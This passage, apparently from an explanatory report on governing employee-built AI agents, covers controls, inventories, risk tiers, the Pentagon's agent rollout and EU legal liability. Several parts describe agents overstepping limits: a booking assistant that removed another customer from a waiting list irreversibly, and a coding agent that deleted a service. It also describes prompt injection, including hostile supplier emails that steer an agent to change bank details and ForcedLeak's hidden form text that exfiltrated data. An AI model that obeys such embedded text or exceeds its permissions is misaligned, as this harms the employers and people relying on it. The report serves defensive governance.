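| Block on automatic triggers | Triggers allowed | Less likely, because the clerk sees each email first | The clerk must start every run |
| Personal environment | Off | None once the agent uses the live database | Possibly a premium license |
| Sign-in and sharing limits | Sign-in on, no limit on users | None, because the fraudster uses email | Little |
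| Monitoring with Defender | Off | Less likely | Little, but administrators must set it up |
| Own monitoring rule that blocks changes to bank details | Off | Stops it, if unanswered requests are also blocked | The clerk enters bank changes by hand |
| Approval before each update | Off | Stops it only if the person approving notices the fraud | The clerk reads every request |
| No permission to edit the bank account field | The agent has the clerk's full rights | Stops it | The clerk enters bank changes by hand |

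The control in the last row offers the best trade-off for this agent, which could still update phone numbers and contacts on its own. Separating the data groups is just as safe, but the clerk could no longer use the agent at all. All the controls that stop the change outright are off by default.

Whichever control the company chooses, the clerk still has to call the supplier before entering a new account by hand.

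### How other builders compare

No-code platforms differ in whether an agent needs approval by default before it changes something. OpenAI's workspace agents ask first, while Gumloop's default is "Always allow". Gumloop's makers can instead require approval for every action or only for writing and deleting, or they can forbid a connector's tools. Makers in a hurry are likely to keep the default, so their agents will likely ask for approval in OpenAI's product but not in Gumloop's.

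NinjaCat's *Human-in-the-Loop (v1)* describes a similar control in a builder for marketing teams. Makers can require approval for any tool, and a scheduled run then waits until someone responds. That would suit the supplier agent, which works while the clerk is away. But approval for a whole tool has the same weakness as a policy for a whole action. If one tool updates the entire supplier record, the clerk must either approve every new phone number or let bank changes through unchecked.

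Salesforce's Agentforce runs its customer-facing agents under a dedicated user account, and an administrator decides what that account may do. This avoids giving an agent all of an employee's rights, although the administrator may still grant too many.

A dedicated account didn't prevent every leak. In September 2025, Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack in which hidden text in a web form for sales inquiries could make Agentforce send customer data to an outside address. Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses, so agents could send data only to those addresses. This restriction works even when the model follows the hidden text. It would not stop an agent from changing a bank account number, because changing a record doesn't require sending anything out.

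Vendors' documentation is good evidence of which controls exist and their default settings, but much weaker evidence of how often a filter catches an attack. Outside tests such as Noma's and Zenity's are therefore valuable, even though both companies sell security products.

### Approvals that people click through

Suppose the supplier agent asks the clerk to approve 20 updates a day, and one in 200 is fraudulent. The clerk will see a fraud about once every ten working days. The clerk will learn from the other 199 requests that approving is safe and that reading carefully only slows the work, a problem known as approval fatigue. Microsoft's planned option to approve a tool for the whole session would save clicks, but one click could cover a fraudulent request later in the same session.

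Web browsers offer some evidence of how people respond to repeated warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked through less than 25% of warnings about malware and phishing. Browsing the web differs from approving payments at work, and the two browsers had different users. Still, the results suggest that people do not ignore all warnings equally, so the design and subject of an approval request probably matter.

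The company should therefore require approval only for changes that could do serious harm. If the agent updated phone numbers without approval and asked only about bank accounts, the clerk might see one request a day instead of 20. The request should show the old account number, the new one and the sender's address, taken directly from the database and the email. A summary by the model would be less safe, because an email that misled the model could also distort its summary.

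Even a careful reader can't tell from a well-written email whether a supplier has changed banks. If the clerk only compares the request with the email, the approval confirms that the agent copied the account number correctly, but the account could still belong to a fraudster. The approval form could require the clerk to record whom they called to confirm the change, and when. Some people would invent an entry, but that is harder to do without thinking than pressing a button.

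### Controls that drive makers away

Some inconvenience is useful because it gives people time to reconsider. Bargury (2024), in *Citizen Development Moves Too Fast for Its Own Good*, gives the example of an employee who starts to email a confidential report from a personal account, hesitates and deletes the draft. An automation that sends files to a vendor would send a sensitive file along with the rest. Bargury therefore recommends letting employees build freely and stepping in when their work involves outside parties or data. Bargury warns that if there is too much friction, the company will lose the benefits or people will get around the controls.

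This is an opinion piece without data, and Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells such controls. The research on bans supports the concern about hidden use, but it doesn't show how strict a platform can be before makers leave it. The risk probably depends on whether the clerk has another way to get the work done. If the clerk gets only an error message that the mail and database connectors cannot be combined, an outside service that accepts both will look attractive.

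Microsoft lets administrators include a contact address and a link in data policy error messages, which takes almost no effort and shows the clerk whom to ask. The central team could also offer approved components. *Copilot Extensibility FAQ’s*, written for NHS staff, says that a set of connectors has passed a risk assessment and is on by default, though makers should still choose among them carefully. For the purchasing department, a ready-made action that updates only supplier contacts would be more useful than a list of forbidden connectors. The clerk could finish most of the agent in an afternoon and would have less reason to handle the supplier mail elsewhere.

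## Inventory and review

Someone can remove the supplier agent's permission to edit bank accounts in a few minutes, but only if they know the agent exists. Organizations usually keep track of agents in an inventory that lists each agent, its owner and what it can access. The central team can use it to decide which agents to examine first and to find out whom to call when one misbehaves, but an inventory alone doesn't make any agent safer.

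### What the record must hold

Eight entries cover most of what a reviewer needs. The builder can fill in some of them automatically, while others need a person.

| Entry | The supplier agent | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The clerk and a second person in purchasing | The platform records the maker, but the department must name the second owner |
| Purpose | Update suppliers' details from incoming mail | The clerk |
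| Data | Supplier database, purchasing handbook, spreadsheet of account numbers | The platform lists the sources, but a person must say which are sensitive |
| Connectors | Read mail, look up a supplier, update a record, send a reply | The platform |
| Credentials | The clerk's own sign-in | The platform names the account, but the database holds its rights |
| Trigger | Any new message in the supplier inbox | The platform |
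| Users | The purchasing department, and in effect anyone who writes to the inbox | The platform lists the department but not the outsiders |
| Last change | The date and what changed | The platform |

The credentials entry is the easiest to misread. A record might show that the agent updates suppliers under the clerk's account, but not that the account can edit every field for every supplier. If the clerk is promoted and gains access to more of the database, the agent gains the same access through its existing actions. The date of the agent's last change stays the same because nobody has edited it.

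### Finding the agents

The easiest place to look is the builder's own registry, which for Microsoft means Agent 365 and the Entra directory. Copilot Studio now gives every new agent an Entra identity, so a new supplier agent should appear in the directory even if the clerk never reports it, though an older one may not.

A registry can list only the agents that some product or person reports to it. If the clerk used an outside service under a personal account, the central team would have to find traces of it in other records. Mail system logs may show that an unfamiliar application has permission to read the supplier inbox, network logs may show traffic to an AI service, and expense claims may include a subscription. The team can tell from each trace that something is connected, but usually not what it is for.

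Large organizations often run several builders at once. The US Defense Department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, began with Google's Gemini. In August 2026 the department added Grok and a version of ChatGPT that includes custom GPTs (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports plans to widen access to the programming interface so that staff who can write scripts can build more advanced automations. A list drawn only from Google's builder would miss the custom GPTs and the scripted automations.

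The remaining method is to ask people. In January 2026, according to Executive Gov, a Navy Department memo gave commands 15 days to report all current and planned generative AI capabilities on classified and unclassified systems. Such a survey can find tools that no registry covers, but it goes out of date quickly. The Navy's came six weeks before the department's staff could build agents with Google's tool. Employees are also unlikely to answer honestly if they expect to lose a tool or get into trouble, so a company might promise not to punish anyone who reports an agent by a certain date.

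### Agents without an owner

An orphaned agent still runs but no longer has anyone responsible for it. If it has an automatic trigger, it can keep changing records after its author leaves, whereas a spreadsheet does nothing until somebody opens it.

If the supplier agent uses the clerk's account, it will probably lose its connections when the clerk leaves the company and IT closes the account, and supplier mail may pile up before anyone notices. If the clerk only changes departments and keeps the same access, the agent continues to run, and the database still records its changes as the clerk's. An agent with its own account continues to run no matter who leaves.

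A second owner helps in all three cases, as does an expiry date after which the agent stops unless an owner confirms that the department still needs it. The company can also add agents to the checklist it uses when employees leave or change jobs, alongside laptops and door passes. Retiring an agent also takes some care, and the Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the Australian government, includes decommissioning in its standard for agents. For the supplier agent, the safest order is to switch it off, wait a few weeks to see whether anyone complains, and then delete it and cancel its access to the mailbox and database.

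### Changes after approval

An approval can go out of date quickly. If the clerk connects the supplier agent to the accounting system after the central team has approved it, the team might not notice until the next yearly review, which could be months away. The team could instead approve only a specific configuration and require a new review when the maker adds a connector or action, switches to another account, changes the trigger or shares the agent more widely. Software can detect these changes by comparing the current settings with the approved ones.

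Edits to the instructions are harder to judge. Deleting one sentence about verifying senders could matter more than rewriting the whole greeting, and makers edit too often for a person to read every version. A better check is to rerun the agent on a set of old emails, including a few hostile ones, after each edit and on a schedule to catch the effects of model updates.

### Four questions and three tiers

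Few central teams can examine every agent closely, so most need risk tiers, which group agents that could do similar harm and give them the same depth of review. Four questions are enough to initially sort agents into tiers.

| Question | Lower risk | Higher risk | The supplier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data can it read? | Public, or open to all staff | Personal, financial or secret | Every supplier's account number |
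| What actions can it take? | Search and draft | Change records or send messages outside | Both higher-risk actions |
| Who can trigger it? | Signed-in colleagues | Outsiders | Anyone who knows the address |
| Can the harm be undone? | Yes, easily | No, or only at great cost | The record can be corrected, but a payment may be lost |

An agent belongs in the high tier if it could do irreversible harm, or if outsiders can trigger it and it either reads sensitive data or changes records. It belongs in the low tier if all four answers are on the lower-risk side. Every other agent goes in the middle tier. An assistant that answers staff questions about the holiday policy is in the low tier, and one that drafts appraisals from personnel files for a signed-in manager is in the middle. The supplier agent meets both conditions for the high tier.

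Low-tier agents might need only an inventory entry and an automatic check of settings. A trained colleague outside the department could spend an hour reviewing each middle-tier agent. High-tier agents need a full review, including tests with hostile input, before anyone relies on them. Adding up points for the four answers would be simpler, but three harmless answers could then outweigh one irreversible action.

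Makers should answer the last question for everything the agent's access lets it do, which may go well beyond the intended task. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that a user in Australia asked to book gym classes, a task most people would have rated as low risk. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal.

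Suppose the company removes the supplier agent's permission to edit bank accounts. Under these rules the agent stays in the high tier, because outsiders can still make it change records, including phone numbers. Phone numbers matter because the clerk verifies new bank details by calling the supplier on the number on file. A fraudster could have the agent replace that number, wait a week, and then write about a new bank account. When the clerk called to verify the account, the fraudster would answer. To prevent this, the clerk could call a number from the signed contract, which the agent cannot edit. A reviewer who knows purchasing might spot the problem, but one who looks only at settings probably wouldn't.

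### Singapore's framework and the banks

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. Under the framework, organizations should assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it. The factors it lists overlap heavily with the four questions: access to sensitive data, the ability to write as well as read, and whether the agent's actions are reversible. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks, proposed separate guidelines in November 2025. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate how material each use is.

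Banks already work this way with the mathematical models they use to set prices and measure risk. In a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve advised banks to keep an inventory of models, including recently retired ones, and to have people independent of the developers challenge them, with more rigor for more important models. A supervisory statement from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, asks banks to sort their models into tiers. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, advised in 2013 that banks relying on spreadsheets for risk data should have policies for end-user computing. Supervisors revise this guidance, so a bank should check which version currently applies.

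The independent check, which the clerk's agent never had, is the part most worth copying, but it can fail. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives while using a new risk model that ran partly on spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. According to the bank's report on the losses, its model review group had approved the model. The formula didn't cause the trades, but it shows that reviewers can approve a flawed model if they don't test it well enough.

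Agents are harder to inventory than bank models because a clerk can build an agent in an afternoon. Specialists usually take months to build a bank model, so its owner has time to register it and wait for a review.

### The Pentagon's 103,000 agents

The best-documented case of rapid agent building comes from the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 and added Google's Agent Designer to it on March 10, 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, describes Agent Designer as a tool for building agents in plain language for unclassified work, such as drafting award submissions and breaking projects into checklists. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, all three million personnel could build agents, even without coding experience, and share them with their teams for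 immediate use.

Pentagon workers built over 103,000 AI agents in less than five weeks, an unnamed official says in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. The official also counted 1.1 million sessions, or about 11 per agent, where a session means one person using one agent once. By mid-April there were about 180,000 sessions a week, which is fewer than two per agent and below the weekly average since launch. Many of the agents were probably experiments that their makers dropped. Some of the most popular ones drafted routine staff documents, such as reports on lessons learned, for a person to review.

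Asked about security, the official pointed to the platform's authorization to operate, a formal decision to accept the risk of running a system. The authorization is at Impact Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest for environments that hold sensitive unclassified data. It helps safeguard the servers and the data on them, but it cannot show whether an analyst's agent adds up a budget correctly or whether a maker has shared confidential files with colleagues who shouldn't see them. SoftwareSeni, a software vendor, makes the same objection on its blog and adds that code review was not mandatory. Similarly, the clerk's company approved a builder without ever examining the supplier agent.

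Officials did mention other safeguards. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, praised a test and evaluation team that was working on how to assess the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI, which suggests the methods were still being developed. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says the department has clear written policies and guardrails, and compares them to the rules for using a web browser. The comparison works for an employee asking a chatbot a question, but less well for an agent that one person builds and hundreds of colleagues rely on, because those colleagues may not know what it reads or how it reaches its answers.

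The critics cited by Breaking Defense pointed only to failures outside the Pentagon. In one, an Amazon coding agent reportedly deleted and rebuilt a software service, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent that drafts a report for someone to check could hardly do that. Andrew Mapes, another senior official in the department's AI office, argued that moving slowly is also dangerous because adversaries will not wait. That is a reasonable argument for letting staff build agents, but not for leaving the riskiest ones unreviewed.

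More cautious advice came from within the department. On April 30, seven weeks after the launch, the NSA (2026), the department's signals intelligence agency, joined Australian and other partners in recommending that organizations deploy agents in stages, with explicit accountability and rigorous monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advises limiting agents to low-risk tasks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the joint guidance calls for human approval where mistakes would be serious, such as before an agent deletes critical records. Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reports that the Pentagon staged its rollout by network, starting with unclassified networks and planning to extend the agents to classified ones later. But it gave the builder to everyone on the unclassified networks at once.

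Training lagged behind use. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that the platform had more than 1.2 million users and had trained more than 30,000 people, or about one in 40. By June, 50,000 had signed up and there was a waiting list, according to Michael. The department offers free live and on-demand courses, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to work the tools into their routines "immediately", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. One senior enlisted leader complained to DefenseScoop about receiving no training before the launch.

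Later counts of the agents differ. In May, the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* put the number deployed at "hundreds of thousands". The same month, Stanley, who heads the department's AI office, gave Congress a figure of over 60,000. That office, the CDAO (2026), repeated "hundreds of thousands" on June 26, but ten days later Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, still reported "more than 100,000". The highest figure, more than half a million, appears in Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, which supplies the builder. The official statements are compatible with this figure but don't confirm it.

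Some of these totals may include deleted experiments, while others may cover only shared agents. The department has not explained the differences, though it may well have a better count internally. ServiceNow, which sells a product for managing agents, asks in *Why the DOW’s 100,000 agents need an AI Control Tower* what is running, who owns it and whether it complies with the rules. The published totals do not include this information.

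Staff turnover makes ownership of agents more urgent. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, says the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation program. Agents were helping the remaining staff keep up, so more work will come to depend on agents whose makers may also leave.

By September, the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Stanley's stated concern was a shortage of computing capacity, but a more selective approach to agents might also make them easier to oversee.

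### How many reviewers it would take

The Pentagon's figures make it possible to estimate the cost of reviewing everything. If *N* agents each need *h* hours of review within *w* weeks, and a reviewer works 40 hours a week, the number of full-time reviewers is:

*N* × *h* / (40 × *w*)

Reviewing each of the 103,000 agents for one hour over the same five weeks would take about 515 reviewers. If the department instead spent ten hours on each of the riskiest 2% (2,060 agents), it would need about 103 reviewers.

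These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published how many of the agents are risky. The second figure also excludes the time needed to find the 2%. Having a person spend three minutes sorting each agent would require about 26 more reviewers.

An organization with three million people could find 515 reviewers, although they would need to understand both agents and the work the agents do. The larger difficulty is that the job would never end, because makers keep building new agents and changing old ones. About 57 reviewers, each working 1,800 hours, could spend an hour on every agent in the backlog over a year, but some dangerous agents would then run for months before anyone examined them.

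### Sampling and automated review

Reviewing a random sample takes much less work than reviewing every agent and gives a good estimate of how common a problem is, but it is a poor way to find the specific agents that have it. If 2,060 of the 103,000 agents are risky, a random sample of 1% would include about 21 of them and leave the rest running.

Sampling is more useful for checking whether the tiers are right. Suppose the department puts 98% of its agents in lower tiers, reviews 300 of these at random and finds none that belongs in the high tier. It can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agents in the lower tiers belong in the high tier. With roughly 101,000 agents in the lower tiers, that could still mean up to about 1,000 in the wrong tier. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower that limit to about 100, but at an hour per agent, the review would take 15 people five weeks.

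Software can do much of the sorting. An exact rule can flag every agent that runs when mail arrives and has permission to change a database, because the platform stores both facts as settings. This rule would have flagged the supplier agent on the day the clerk published it. It cannot determine whether the company could recover from a mistake, or whether a file is sensitive unless someone has labeled it.

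A language model could read the instructions and knowledge files to fill some of these gaps, but it would make mistakes. If it caught 95% of the risky agents and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would find about 1,957 of the 2,060 risky agents and raise about 5,047 false alarms. If each risky agent took ten hours to review and each false alarm took one hour to dismiss, the department would need about 123 reviewers, only 20 more than with perfect sorting. The hundred or so risky agents that the model would miss are a more serious problem. Exact rules should therefore sort the agents first, and the model should only add agents to the high tier, never remove them.

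### What a wrong tier costs

Placing a harmless agent in the high tier wastes about ten hours of review and delays its maker, who may give up or turn to an outside service. It can be far more harmful to place a dangerous agent in the low tier, and that mistake may last because the label gives everyone a reason not to review the agent again.

Suppose a full review of the supplier agent costs $1,000 in staff time and a successful fraud would cost $200,000. The review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that fraud by more than half a percentage point. An agent that answers questions about the holiday policy could hardly do enough damage to justify the same expense. When it is unclear which tier an agent belongs in, it makes sense to choose the higher one if money could leave the company and the lower one if the worst outcome is a bad draft.

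The clerk's answers are a weak basis for choosing the agent's tier. If asked what the agent does, the clerk would honestly say that it updates suppliers' contact details, which sounds like routine office work. But the settings show that it can overwrite any bank account on file at a stranger's request. The central team should therefore work out the tier from the settings wherever it can, and ask the clerk mainly about what the settings don't show, such as how soon the company would notice a wrong payment.

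## Legal responsibility for an employee's agent

Suppose nobody reviews the supplier agent, and the employer pays $200,000 to a fraudster as a result. Four parties contributed to the loss: the clerk who wrote the instructions, the employer that let the agent work on its mail and records, the platform company that supplied the builder, and the developer that trained the model that changed the account number. (The last two are sometimes the same company.) The supplier will almost certainly demand its money from the employer. It is harder to say whether the employer can pass on any of the loss.

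### Why outsiders turn to the employer

The company has paid a fraudster instead of the supplier. In most legal systems it still owes the supplier the money under their contract, unless the supplier's carelessness helped the fraudster. The supplier doesn't have to show which employee or software made the mistake.

People without a contract, such as job applicants, can usually hold the employer responsible too, because the law makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Common-law countries call this vicarious liability. The usual reasons for this rule are that the employer profits from the work, decides how to organize it and can insure against accidents.

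An employer may be liable for an employee's conduct even if it forbade that conduct. In an English case from 1862, a London bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses, but it was still liable when one of them did, because the driver was doing the company's work at the time. But in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who published colleagues' payroll data out of a personal grudge. A clerk who builds an agent to clear the supplier inbox is much more like the bus driver, because the clerk is also doing the employer's work.

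The employer can't shift the blame to the agent. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about refunds, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The case involved only a few hundred dollars and doesn't bind other courts, but the argument would probably work no better for a larger sum.

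### What the platform contract covers

Contracts for business software typically require the vendor to keep the service running and secure. The customer remains responsible for who gets access, which data they connect, what they build and whether the use is lawful. Vendors tend to cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. The employer would have a reasonable claim if the platform did not work as documented, for example if an approval step let changes through without approval, but a weak one if the platform did what the clerk set it up to do.

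A claim against the model developer is weaker still. If the developer sells its model through the platform company, the employer may have no contract with the developer. The employer would also find it difficult to prove that the model was at fault rather than the instructions. A revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But it only lets individuals claim for losses such as injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so it wouldn't help a company that paid a fraudster or an applicant who lost the chance of a job.

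### A recruiter builds a ranking agent

The EU's AI Act assigns duties in more detail, at least for some agents. Suppose a recruiter with no technical training works at a company in the EU and has 300 applications for one sales job. The recruiter uses the company's agent builder to make an agent that scores each CV out of 100 against the job description and lists the best 20. The company licensed the builder for general office work, and nobody outside the HR department knows about the agent.

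The agent is an AI system under the Act, even though the recruiter wrote no code. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as recommendations.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by their purpose. Its Annex III lists eight areas, including employment, where it names systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. One example on the European Commission's *Employment* page is nearly identical to the recruiter's agent. The tool scores and ranks candidates for recruiters, who can override it. The Commission classes it as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision.

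Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having a person check the list doesn't take the agent out of the high-risk category, because human involvement cannot change what a system is for. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. Exempt examples include scheduling interviews, confirming a professional license in an official register, and organizing CVs in a searchable database. The recruiter couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the work among three agents, because the draft treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

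The supplier agent, by contrast, is not high-risk under the Act, because updating suppliers' bank details is not one of the uses in Annex III, which covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that reviewed only high-risk agents would not review the supplier agent, even though it could cost the company $200,000.

### Deployer or provider

A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its authority. The employer fits this definition because the recruiter uses the agent for the company's hiring. The definition includes individuals, so it doesn't expressly exclude the recruiter, but a recruiter doing the company's work acts under the company's authority.

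According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell applicants that they are subject to it. They must also follow the provider's instructions for use, but nobody has written any in this case.

Providers have the more demanding role under the Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so an employer can be a provider without selling anything. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, and show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. An employer can carry out this assessment itself for a recruitment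 system, but it still needs evidence that the system complies.

Another way to become a provider, and take on the provider's duties, is to change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk (Article 25(1)(c)). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this rule to a hypothetical company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a tool that ranks applicants from their CVs. The company becomes the provider because it changed the system's purpose, regardless of the technical work it did. It used a programming interface and a carefully designed prompt, but the same reasoning covers a recruiter who picked options from a menu.

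The platform company then stops being the provider of that system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, it must still give the new provider technical documentation, descriptions of known failures and access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A clause in the platform's terms could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties but without the information to carry them out.

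### Where lawyers disagree

If the platform company has not clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it is less certain who the provider is. DLA Piper (2026) argues that users of multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot may take on provider duties because they decide what the tools are for. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reads the Commission's draft as making the general-purpose system itself high-risk if its instructions and marketing don't consistently exclude such uses. On that reading, the platform company would already be the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25(1)(c) would not move the role to the employer, because it applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. The employer might still be the provider of the agent as a new system, which could depend on whether an internal tool the recruiter named "CV ranker" is in service under the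 employer's name.

A platform's terms may not settle legal responsibility. For example, terms that forbid hiring decisions "without human review" still allow an agent to rank candidates with human review. The European Commission's draft treats that use as high-risk too, so the vendor has arguably not excluded high-risk use.

Lawyers also differ on how much an AI system must help with hiring to count as high-risk. Ropes & Gray advises that general assistants used for tasks such as drafting job adverts and annual reviews are generally not high-risk, even when managers use them around personnel decisions. Schnurr is less sure about HR staff who ask a general assistant to summarize CVs or systematically compare candidates' skills. A low threshold would turn many employers into providers, which Schnurr thinks conflicts with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Schnurr wrote the paper for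 the think tank CERRE, whose members include Microsoft, though the views are Schnurr's own. The recruiter's agent is easier to classify as high-risk than either of these uses because it scores people.

Schnurr also raises a problem specific to agents. An agent with broad access to company systems might rank candidates on its own initiative while carrying out a vaguer request, such as preparing for next week's interviews. Article 25(1)(c) is written for cases where someone chooses a high-risk purpose, but here nobody would have chosen one.

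Later edits cause similar problems. An unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or intended purpose counts as a "substantial modification" and requires a new conformity assessment. Schnurr expects this to apply when an HR department extends a hiring tool to internal promotions and adds analysis of applicants' videos. It is less clear whether new scoring weights or a newer model from the vendor would count. A provider can describe expected changes in the first assessment, but a recruiter who rewrites the instructions every few days is unlikely to have planned those edits in advance.

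The Commission has planned further guidelines on substantial modification and on the division of responsibilities between suppliers and customers. Its draft guidelines on classification are not binding, as SRD Rechtsanwälte points out, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for amending the Act. The National Law Review reports that the regulation took effect on July 27 and moved the start date for high-risk employment systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same new date.

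Article 111 of the Act exempts high-risk systems that were already in service when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent built before then may therefore be exempt, but an employer would be unwise to rely on this because makers change their agents easily and often.

Some rules already apply to the recruiter's agent. Employers may not use AI to infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, so a feature that judged applicants' enthusiasm from their faces on video could be illegal. Employers must also take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI for them, though they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Until July, they had to ensure a sufficient level as best they could. The European Union justified the change mainly by the burden on smaller companies. The weaker duty still covers the recruiter,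 and a company that gave its HR department an agent builder without any training would struggle to show that it had taken any such measures.

### Data protection law for the same agent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and for now it requires more of this employer than the AI Act does. Its main duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. For job applications, the controller is the employer. The platform company is normally a processor, which handles the data on the employer's instructions.

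Before starting any processing that is likely to be high-risk, the controller must carry out an impact assessment covering what it will do with the data, whether it needs to, what could go wrong for the people concerned, and how it will reduce those risks. The GDPR requires this in particular for systematic and extensive automated evaluation that leads to decisions with serious effects. European regulators also advise an assessment in most cases that show two of nine warning signs, which include scoring people and using new technology. Under that advice, using an agent to rank applicants probably calls for an assessment, even if ranking them for a single job isn't extensive.

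Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A human chooses whom to interview from the 20 applicants on the list, but if the recruiter never opens the other 280 applications, the agent has in effect rejected them. The Court of Justice took a similar view in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

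The employer may make such decisions if they are necessary for entering into a contract, if a law authorizes them or if the applicant explicitly consents. Consent is doubtful when applicants fear they won't get the job if they refuse. For decisions based on necessity or consent, applicants must also be able to give their side, contest the result and have a person intervene. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an employer should check the current text.

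In a real review, the recruiter would read enough of the lower-ranked applications to notice when the agent is wrong, and would have the time and authority to change the order. This would take back some of the time the agent saved, but it is the only way the recruiter would discover, for example, that the agent marks down applicants for career breaks. That practice could expose the company to a discrimination claim whatever the AI Act requires.

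### Singapore and the voluntary standards

Singapore's framework of January 2026 is voluntary, so an employer breaks no law by ignoring it. It covers agents in general instead of listing high-risk uses. It recommends making particular people accountable for an agent, deciding which of its actions need human approval, and training the employees who use it. An employer that followed this advice would look at both the supplier agent and the recruiter's agent, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules cover only the recruiter's.

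Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act is binding and regulates how companies use applicants' data, although it has no general counterpart to the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. The Act also treats what employees do in the course of their work as the employer's conduct, whether or not the employer knew or approved.

Three other bodies publish widely used guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a framework for managing AI risks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, that outside auditors can certify companies against. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, published a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications in December 2025. None of these is law, but a customer can make one binding by writing it into a contract, and a court may take it as evidence of what a careful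 company would have done.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to the EU's "harmonised standards" is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. An ISO certificate doesn't create this presumption, so it carries less legal weight. According to the European Parliament's timeline, one harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

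| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: impact assessment, limits on automated decisions | Binding | Applies |
| AI Act: ban on inferring emotions at work | Binding | Applies |
| AI Act: support for AI literacy | Binding | Applies, in a weaker form since July |
| AI Act: provider and deployer duties for recruitment systems | Binding from the start date | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
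| Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems | Not binding | Draft from May 2026 |
| Singapore's framework, NIST, ISO/IEC 42001, OWASP | Voluntary | Available |

### Duties for an agent nobody has reported

The employer can meet almost none of these duties unless it knows about the agent. It can't assess the agent's impact in advance, assign someone to oversee it or tell applicants about it if only the recruiter knows it exists. Suppose a rejected applicant uses the right of access under the GDPR to ask whether the employer made an automated decision. The privacy officer checks the official hiring software, finds no ranking feature and answers in good faith that it did not. That answer is wrong, so the employer has also misinformed the applicant.

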